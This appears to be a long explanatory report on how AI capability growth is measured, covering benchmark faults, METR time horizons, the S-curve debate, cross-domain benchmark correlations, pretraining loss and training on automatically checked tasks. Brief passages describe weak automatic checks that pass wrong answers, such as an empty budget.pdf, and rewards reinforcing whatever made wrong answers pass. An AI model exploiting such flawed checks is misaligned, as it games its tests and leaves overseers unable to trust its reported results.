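SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, became unreliable before models reached a perfect score. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

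Faulty checks lower the maximum score a model can get. If they reject every answer to a tenth of the tasks, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that actually solves 95% of the tasks scores 86%, and a successor that solves 98% scores 88%. The successor is about one log-odds unit better, but its score rises by only about 0.24 units. In the middle of the range, the same fault reduces the measured gain by only about 15%. Progress in a domain with a flawed test can therefore seem to slow as models improve, even when they keep improving at the same rate.

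Leaked problems can make growth look faster than it is. Newer models are more likely to have trained on the problems and their solutions, so their scores can rise without any gain in ability. This could have contributed to the unusually short doubling time of about 70 days that Kwa and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, though they suspected the cause was the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

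Errors in a test's answer key limit high-reliability forecasts most. If 2% of a suite's tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%. METR points out that every model's estimated 99% time horizon would then be zero.

### Which tasks get tested

Most benchmark developers, including METR, choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. They therefore tend not to test domains where they expect no progress, so the average measured growth rate is likely to be higher than the average across all work.

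The way test developers choose tasks can also hide differences in growth rates between domains that have tests. Suppose ability rises by four log-odds units a year in one domain and by one unit a year in another. In each domain, developers pick tasks on which they expect models to score 50% in a year's time. If they are right, models reach 50% on both tests after a year. Comparing those times would show how well the developers predicted progress, but not which domain improved faster. The starting scores would show that, because they would be about 2% in the fast domain and 27% in the slow one.

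METR compared nine benchmarks and found similar growth rates in many domains. A critic of METR's trend, writing on the news site Transformer, raises a related objection, that the benchmarks share the same faults. Many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI developers tune their models for all of them. These faults could make growth look similar across domains even if it isn't. The objection weakens the case that growth is similar across all work, but it doesn't show that growth is different in untested domains.

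### Token budgets and agent set-ups

A model's score also depends on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write during a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with far larger budgets than usual. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory and submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain compared with scores at the largest budget that evaluators commonly use.

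| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

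Comparing mathematics with software at the usual budgets understates mathematics. Extra tokens aren't necessarily more useful in mathematics, though, since the budget rose tenfold there and less than twofold in software. The FrontierMath result is also imprecise. It comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain is between one and two problems per model, and the gain varied greatly between models.

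McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores when the token limit is high, because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later models generally continued to improve. On a set of 71 cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, twenty times the limit AISI used to estimate its cyber doubling times.

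The test budget can greatly change the measured growth rate. Suppose the best model's horizon doubles twice in a year under a fixed budget, a doubling time of six months. Suppose also that a larger budget adds nothing to the older model's horizon but adds 1.8 doublings to the newer model's, the gain Lyptus measured for GPT-5.3 Codex. The horizon then doubles 3.8 times in the year, and the doubling time falls to just over three months.

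Newer models don't always gain more from a larger reasoning budget, though. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compared low and high reasoning budgets on 161 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% to 55.9% with the high budget, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%. Hitting a token limit also doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed tasks on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, but a much larger budget barely raised its success rate.

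Tests that limit spending per task penalise expensive models. On *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50. One dollar bought very few of its expensive tokens, and it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. If each new model costs more per token than the last, a fixed dollar limit will make progress look slow. The scores might still be useful to an employer with a fixed budget, but they would be a poor guide to what the models can do.

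Scores also depend on whether models can resubmit answers. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised scores by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 6.4 on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 without it. These scores count a task as solved if any submitted answer is correct, so they overstate the results for a user who can't tell which answer is correct.

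### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

Time horizons avoid some problems with percentage scores, but they depend on longer tasks being harder for AI. For the same gain in ability, horizons grow faster where the time a task takes humans is a weaker predictor of its difficulty for AI. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a gain of one log-odds unit lengthens the horizon by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 doublings. With a slope of 0.1, where success hardly depends on task length, the same gain would produce 10 doublings, a thousandfold increase.

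This is why METR left video questions out of its main comparison. A similar problem arises within software. SWE-Lancer is a set of priced freelance programming jobs, and price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes. But OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with models' success rates. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizon wrote in a METR note on the measure's limits that the reason is still unknown. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that the time people need for a task poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

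Human time predicts difficulty well overall on METR's own suite, but an October 2026 study by Nguyen and Fithian found the link nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that the flat stretch wasn't just a product of using a more flexible curve, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve and a straight line to four groups at a time, and predicted the results on the fifth. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curve moved some of those horizons outside METR's published 95% intervals.

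Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's trend is therefore a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful.

The conversion still matters for comparisons between domains. If the flat stretch runs from 2 to 30 minutes in software and from 2 to 8 hours in another domain, their horizons will surge at different times. The two domains would then appear to overtake each other even if ability grew at the same steady rate in both. Nobody knows the shape of the relation beyond the longest existing tasks, which take people about 30 hours.

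Errors in the human times distort growth rates less. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler included failed human attempts, because a person who gives up on a task after five hours would probably have needed longer to finish it. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time, however, always changed by less than 10%.

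Errors in task times affect the long-run trend less than the recent one because the long-run trend covers a wider range. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. A twofold error in people's times on the longest tasks would change that total by one doubling. Over the past two years alone, the same error would change six measured doublings to five or seven, and a four-month doubling time to 4.8 or 3.4 months. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 even if its long-run rate is right.

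Changing the tasks had little effect on the long-run rate either. When METR switched to its new suite, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which set the early end of the trend line, so the comparison was unlikely to show a large change.

### Is the trend an S-curve?

A more basic objection is that the growth may not be exponential at all. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well. An S-curve rises faster and faster until a turning point, then slows as it approaches a ceiling:

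h = cσ(k(d − d₀))

Here h is the time horizon, c is the ceiling, d is the date, d₀ is the date of the turning point and k controls how steep the curve is. Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The way that comparison measures error favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. On the raw scale, a one-second error for GPT-2 has almost no effect, even though it is half the model's horizon, and a handful of recent models determine the result. METR knows the horizons of those models only to within a factor of about two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to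 fit them. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have ruled out exponential growth.

They also proposed a reason for growth to slow. In their second model, a language model's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from training it to reason, and each follows its own S-curve. Base ability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning kept the total rising. A series of such advances can look like a single exponential, but growth ends when the last one levels off unless another arrives. In this model, reasoning reaches its turning point on 6 June 2026, and the forecast separates from METR's exponential in about July 2026.

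METR rejects S-curves on the grounds that the growth hasn't slowed, and that the early part of the curve can't show where the ceiling is. Well before the turning point, the formula is close to

h ≈ c·e^(k(d − d₀))

Doubling c and moving d₀ later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged. Ceilings of 10 hours and 1,000 hours can therefore fit the early data almost equally well, and small measurement errors determine which fits better.

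Data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule one out either. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four kinds of curve fitted METR's newer data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for any of them.

Later measurements have settled part of the dispute. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. The best measured horizon in June 2025 was about 110 minutes, so a turning point then implies a ceiling of a little under four hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, though the interval included values below that ceiling. In February 2026, less than two weeks after Ge and colleagues posted their paper, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above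 the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to test because METR's suite ran out of hard enough tasks before the forecasts diverged. A saturated suite can also produce a false S-curve, since measured horizons would level off near its longest tasks even if ability kept rising. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially on the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers only one company, but even its low end is faster than the historical rate. The main evidence for a slowdown is Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work, which covers only June to October.

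## Why ability rises in many domains at once

AI progress in software, cyber security and mathematics sped up at roughly the same time. Test distortions are one possible reason. Another is that the same models are tested in all three domains. When a developer releases a better model, its scores usually rise in programming, mathematics and biology together, which makes the domains' growth rates more similar.

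### One model for every domain

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and being a helpful assistant. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that later training gives the model access to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques developers add later mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

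If so, more computing power or a better pretraining algorithm should help in every domain. But it need not help equally. A simple way to write this is

ability in domain d = λ_d G + S_d

where G is the ability all domains share, λ_d (lambda) is how much domain d benefits from it, and S_d is whatever the developer adds for that domain alone. Suppose G rises by 2 units a year. A domain with a λ of 1 and specific gains of 0.5 units a year improves by 2.5 units, while one with a λ of 0.5 and no specific gains improves by 1. Scores in the two domains would rise together with every release, even though one was improving two and a half times as fast. Evidence that scores move together is therefore evidence for a shared G, and says little about whether growth rates are equal.

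Self-driving improved most slowly in METR's comparison, which fits this explanation. Tesla's driver-assistance system is separate from the language models that took the other tests, so it didn't benefit directly when they improved.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured how far different benchmarks agree on which models are better. It used the rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests:

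ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With five models, ρ is 0.7 if the best model on one test comes third on the other, the second and third each move up a place, and the last two stay where they are.

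Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's method note gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) Some pairs may have only five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are imprecise.

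Much of this agreement may just reflect the models' release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, would score lower than Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test, so two benchmarks that include both models will tend to rank them in the same order, whatever the benchmarks measure. Epoch acknowledges the problem and contrasts METR's time horizons, which cover those six years, with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024.

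An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ability in mathematics and programming each rises by one unit a year. Each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses, with a variance of 1 in each domain, and its strength in one domain reveals nothing about the other. If the releases are spread evenly over T years, the yearly rise adds a variance of T²/12, and the expected correlation is

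r = (T²/12) / (T²/12 + 1)

The domains share only a steady rise, yet the correlation between them is 0.75 for models released over six years, slightly higher than Epoch's median. The correlation drops to 0.08 for models released within a single year.

A long span of release dates also makes categories look more alike. Suppose half of the variance in models' strengths and weaknesses is common to all tests in a category. Among models released over six years, the correlation between tests would be 0.88 within categories and 0.75 across them. Among models released over one year, the correlations would be 0.54 and 0.08. The small gap that Epoch found, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, could therefore hide large differences between models of the same generation.

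This objection doesn't change the fact that newer models are better at nearly everything researchers test, so a forecaster can reasonably expect the models of two years from now to be better at most of it too. The correlations are much weaker evidence that a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date will also be unusually good at biology. They also don't show that a slowdown in one domain would spread to the others.

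### One large component and a small one

Principal-component analysis finds patterns across all the scores at once, using a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. The first component would account for nearly all the variation if the benchmarks all measured one ability, but no component would stand out if they measured unrelated abilities.

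In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component is a general factor, since a model with a high value on it scores higher across the benchmarks.

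To see which other components were real, Epoch compared their sizes with those from random tables of the same shape. Only the second came close to standing out from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the article calls the component "Claudiness".

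The analysis probably makes ability look more one-dimensional than it is. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which hides some of the ways a model differs from them. The release-date problem also applies here, because any steady improvement across all benchmarks is counted in the first component.

Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AlphaGo fit the contingent world because it was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else. Early language models looked more like the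 deep world, since learning to predict ordinary web text was enough to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and that didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Progress on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, didn't speed up with reasoning models, which may be another example. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under those conditions.

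Forecasters need to know which explanation is right only if developers neglect some kinds of work. AI would keep improving at that work if the deep explanation is right, but could stall if the contingent one is.

### A four-axis version of the index

The ECI gives each model a single number. In September 2026, researchers published a version that gives four, largely to put people on the same scale as models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can reproduce both results.

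In the new version, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = c + (1 − c) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

This is the item response formula with four abilities (θ) instead of one. Each a is how much the corresponding ability counts on the benchmark, and b is again the difficulty. The constant c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

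The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Forecast for the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, hazardous biology and chemistry questions | Already above every human group |
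| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | Skilled generalists around September 2026, committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | None, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

Each date depends on how far the best models started behind people and how fast they are catching up, so the different dates don't show that the axes are rising at different speeds. The human comparison also means something different on each axis. For example, the science questions reward broad recall, so a model can beat a specialist on them without being able to do the specialist's research.

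Estimating four abilities takes far more data than the researchers had. Only 6% of the cells in their table contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate all four. Even a full table might not have determined the axes, because different sets of abilities and weights can predict the same scores, just as a north–south grid and a diagonal one can describe the same points. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes.

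The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first required better-qualified groups of people to be at least as good on every ability, so a domain expert could never rank below a skilled generalist. With this assumption alone, the fit still had two solutions. The second was an expectation, which the scores could override, that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, would improve on its predecessor, and by more if the gap between releases was longer. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes, but runs with three axes still split between two solutions.

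The second assumption limits what the index can show about shared progress. When a new model has few scores on an axis, the fit assumes the model has improved there, so part of the common rise comes from the assumption. This is why the researchers made no forecast for legacy question answering.

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. On the researchers' measure of fit, it beat the single index by about 1,000, with an uncertainty of 33, and beat a four-axis version without the two assumptions by 107. Some of its advantage over the single index probably comes from the human test-takers and the puzzles that people find easy, because the single index couldn't reproduce those results. The comparison therefore supports the claim that people and AI models have different strengths more strongly than the claim that AI models differ much from one another.

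The forecasts vary more between runs than the axes do. The dates in the table come from six of the ten runs. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed the human groups lower on agentic capabilities and higher on fluid intelligence. In those runs, models were about to overtake every human group on agentic capabilities but were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

### Rising tides in office work

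Benchmarks cover only a small part of the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a much broader range of work, using tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They asked whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", where models go from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks within a short time, or "rising tides", where success rates rise gradually across many tasks.

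The researchers collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers that 41 models gave to examples of 6,648 tasks. The models were released between June 2023 and August 2025. The raters had worked in the relevant occupation and weren't told that the answers came from AI. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that standard.

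The results looked like a rising tide: newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and by similar amounts in most job families. Success also fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A task ten times as long had log-odds of success 0.27 lower, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues found a larger drop, 1.08, in METR's software data.

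Larger models had the greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, and this advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Increasing model size therefore seems to improve performance less evenly than the full set of changes in a new generation does.

Although the job families made similar progress, their success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. In about half of them, success fell measurably as tasks got longer, and in the rest there was no clear relation.

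Because task length has such a weak effect on success, the same data can make progress look fast or slow. Among the leading models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year and fell by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task length. After a year, models could therefore do tasks about 22 times as long with the same success rate (10 to the power of 0.411 / 0.308). At that rate, task length doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6 months for software. Yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate would take more than two years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the success rate because a weak effect of length shortens the doubling time in this way.

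The study's design may also have made job families look more alike. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, about 63% of the catalogue. Another model then turned each task into a written case of about 150 words containing all the necessary information, so a repair technician's work, for example, became a question about repairs. Answers could be no longer than 700 words. The study is good evidence that models' written answers improved at similar rates across occupations, but it didn't test whether models could find the information, use the software or deal with colleagues. Progress on those parts of a job may be less even.

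### Is the shared ability growing faster?

If pretraining supplies much of the shared ability, its progress should give a forecaster information about every domain. Developers measure it by how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call the result the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

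In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found a break in February 2026. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and after the break it fell about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. This means the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by 17% a year, up from about 2%.

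Overall ability hasn't sped up to match the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note from 5 December, reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a corresponding break. The estimate of a sevenfold speed-up in the loss is also imprecise, since other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten times.

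The loss was already a poor guide to ability in the preceding years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's base models differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the growth of METR's software time horizons sped up during that time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest case by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 5 ECI points per doubling, that gap equals more than four doublings of the time horizon. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

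Improvements after pretraining can evidently raise scores in many domains too, so the general factor isn't simply the quality of the base model. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to models also differing in how well they use extra output tokens. Progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while the loss did not change.

The break might reflect a one-off recovery at OpenAI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. Anthropic's data give this some support. Its loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was smaller, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their rates can't be compared directly. If gw is right, the loss should go back to falling more slowly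 once OpenAI has caught up, and extending the new line would overestimate future progress in every domain. There is less than a year of data since the break, which is too little to settle this.

OpenAI's sample is also small and consists only of code. It can't show whether prediction improved as much for biology papers or legal documents.

The ECI's speed-up also happened company by company. A recent LessWrong post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. A change in the benchmarks would probably have affected both companies at once, so the different dates suggest that the models really did start improving faster. They also suggest that the shared ability belongs to each company's models rather than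 to AI as a whole. The frontier trend follows whichever company is ahead, so a second company's speed-up can keep the trend going without making it steeper.

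## Automatic checking of answers

The reasoning models behind the recent speed-up learned largely by practising on problems that a computer can mark. Such problems are common in mathematics and programming but rare in management and nursing. If automatic marking caused the speed-up, forecasters should not expect AI to improve as quickly at work that a computer cannot mark.

### Learning from right and wrong attempts

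Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats a short cycle:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as a competition problem with a known answer.
2. The model attempts it several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program marks each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.

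One common algorithm compares each attempt's mark with the average mark for the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones. The mark doesn't identify which step was wrong, but over many tasks, steps that lead to success become more likely.

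If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. When the chance of success is p, the chance that a group of eight contains both results is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 50%, but 8% when p is 1%. The method works best on tasks that the model already does some of the time, so developers need harder tasks as the model improves.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to minimise:

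loss = −E[verify(y, y*)] + β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer, and verify is the mark the answer receives. E is the average over tasks and attempts. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities (π_θ) have moved from those of a reference model (π_ref), usually the model before this training, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. Training pushes the average mark up while limiting other changes to the model.

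### Cost, speed and reliability

Even a small training run requires marking many answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models in runs of 60 rounds, with 1,024 answers in each round, or 61,440 answers per run. Each run took about three hours on eight graphics chips. If a specialist spent five minutes marking each answer, marking one run would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years.

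More markers would shorten that, but they can't make an individual check faster. If checking each answer took a week-long experiment, the run would last 60 weeks even with 1,024 experiments running at once, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

Errors in an automatic check do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 1% of its tasks, and the check passes 5% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones pass, so about five-sixths of the rewards reinforce whatever made the wrong answers pass. If the model solves half its tasks, the same check passes 500 right answers and only 25 wrong ones.

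A check can also work perfectly and still leave out much of what people want. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked correctly but couldn't easily be used as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Unit tests run code and check only whether it behaves as the programmer specified, so training on them doesn't reward a model for improving these other qualities.

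Writing the tasks costs money too. For tasks that involve operating a computer, *UI-Mate* (2026) requires a starting state, a finished state that the model could reach, and a program R that inspects the computer and satisfies

R(start) = 0 and R(finished) = 1

Writing these tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the set-up and the check all have to agree. *UI-Mate* automates the work and uses a second stage to look for faulty checks and repair them. This stage is needed because a bad check can satisfy both equations. If the instruction is to save a budget as a PDF, a check that only looks for a file called budget.pdf gives 0 at the start and 1 at the end, but it also passes an empty file with that name.

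### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei also predicted that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

Checking an answer can be much easier or much harder than finding one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a program.

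Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to four kinds of check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a secret string on the target system, and a program checks whether the attacker has submitted it.

| Wei's condition | Unit tests | Captured flag | Lean proof | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as a good solution | Yes, as far as the tests cover the request | Yes | Yes, once they agree on the formal statement | Usually |
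| A check takes seconds | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Seconds to minutes for most proofs | No, often days to months |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the target for each attempt | Yes | Only as equipment and staff allow |
| The result closely tracks quality | Partly, since untested faults pass | Yes, unless the flag leaks | Yes | Partly, because measurements are noisy |
| Solutions can be ranked | By the share of tests passed | Only with several flags | No, a proof passes or fails | Often, for example by how tightly a drug binds |

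Laboratory results meet the last condition well, because an experiment often produces a number, while the other checks produce only a pass or a fail. But the results come slowly and in small quantities, and Wei considers speed and volume critical. He attributes AI's slower progress in the physical world to slow iteration.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument but added the condition that it must be possible to reset the task and try again (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer can restore a practice network from a saved copy after every failed attack, but nobody can restore a patient that way after a failed treatment.

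Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and AI might have solved benchmarks of that kind just as quickly.

Google's AlphaEvolve generates possible solutions to a problem, scores them with a program and keeps improving the best ones. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A good check is enough to guide this search because AlphaEvolve only has to solve the given problem, whereas ordinary training has to produce a skill that carries over to new ones.

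The mathematical results of 2026 also fit Wei's argument. Lean can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians could quickly confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Wei's most specific prediction was that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The Riemann proof goes beyond this prediction because a Lean proof fails the fifth condition, though it can be split into smaller steps that Lean checks separately.

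### Checkable tasks that AI does badly

Wei's claim would be weakened if AI were slow to learn tasks with excellent checks. Programs can check the results of computer use, and models have improved at it about as fast as they have at software, though they are still far worse at it. Computer use therefore shows only that a good check doesn't guarantee a high level of ability.

Security exercises may be another case. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's early suite had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly from capture-the-flag contests, and that the model failed all of them. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such tasks because hacking skills are dangerous, and that a developer could raise its measured horizon by training on them. This explanation is a guess, based on six tasks and made without access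 to Anthropic's training data. If it is right, the quality of the check made no difference because Anthropic chose not to use it for training.

METR has had similar trouble separating the two causes. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports METR's speculation about why AI agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on Time Horizon 1.1. One possible reason is that MirrorCode's tasks have precise, checkable specifications. Another is that AI companies may already be training on similar tasks.

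The same post tested several properties of tasks that might explain where AI does unusually well, and found little or no support for any of them. The post attributes this mostly to weaknesses in its data and method. METR's tasks are also poorly suited to testing whether checkability matters, because a computer can mark nearly all of them.

### Epoch AI's search for a speed-up

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML's machine-learning problems. It compared eight types of curve for how a measure changes over time, each fitted to the data.

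| Curve | Formula or rule | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a change of pace |
| Broken line | The computer decides whether and when the slope changes | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by equal amounts |
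| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
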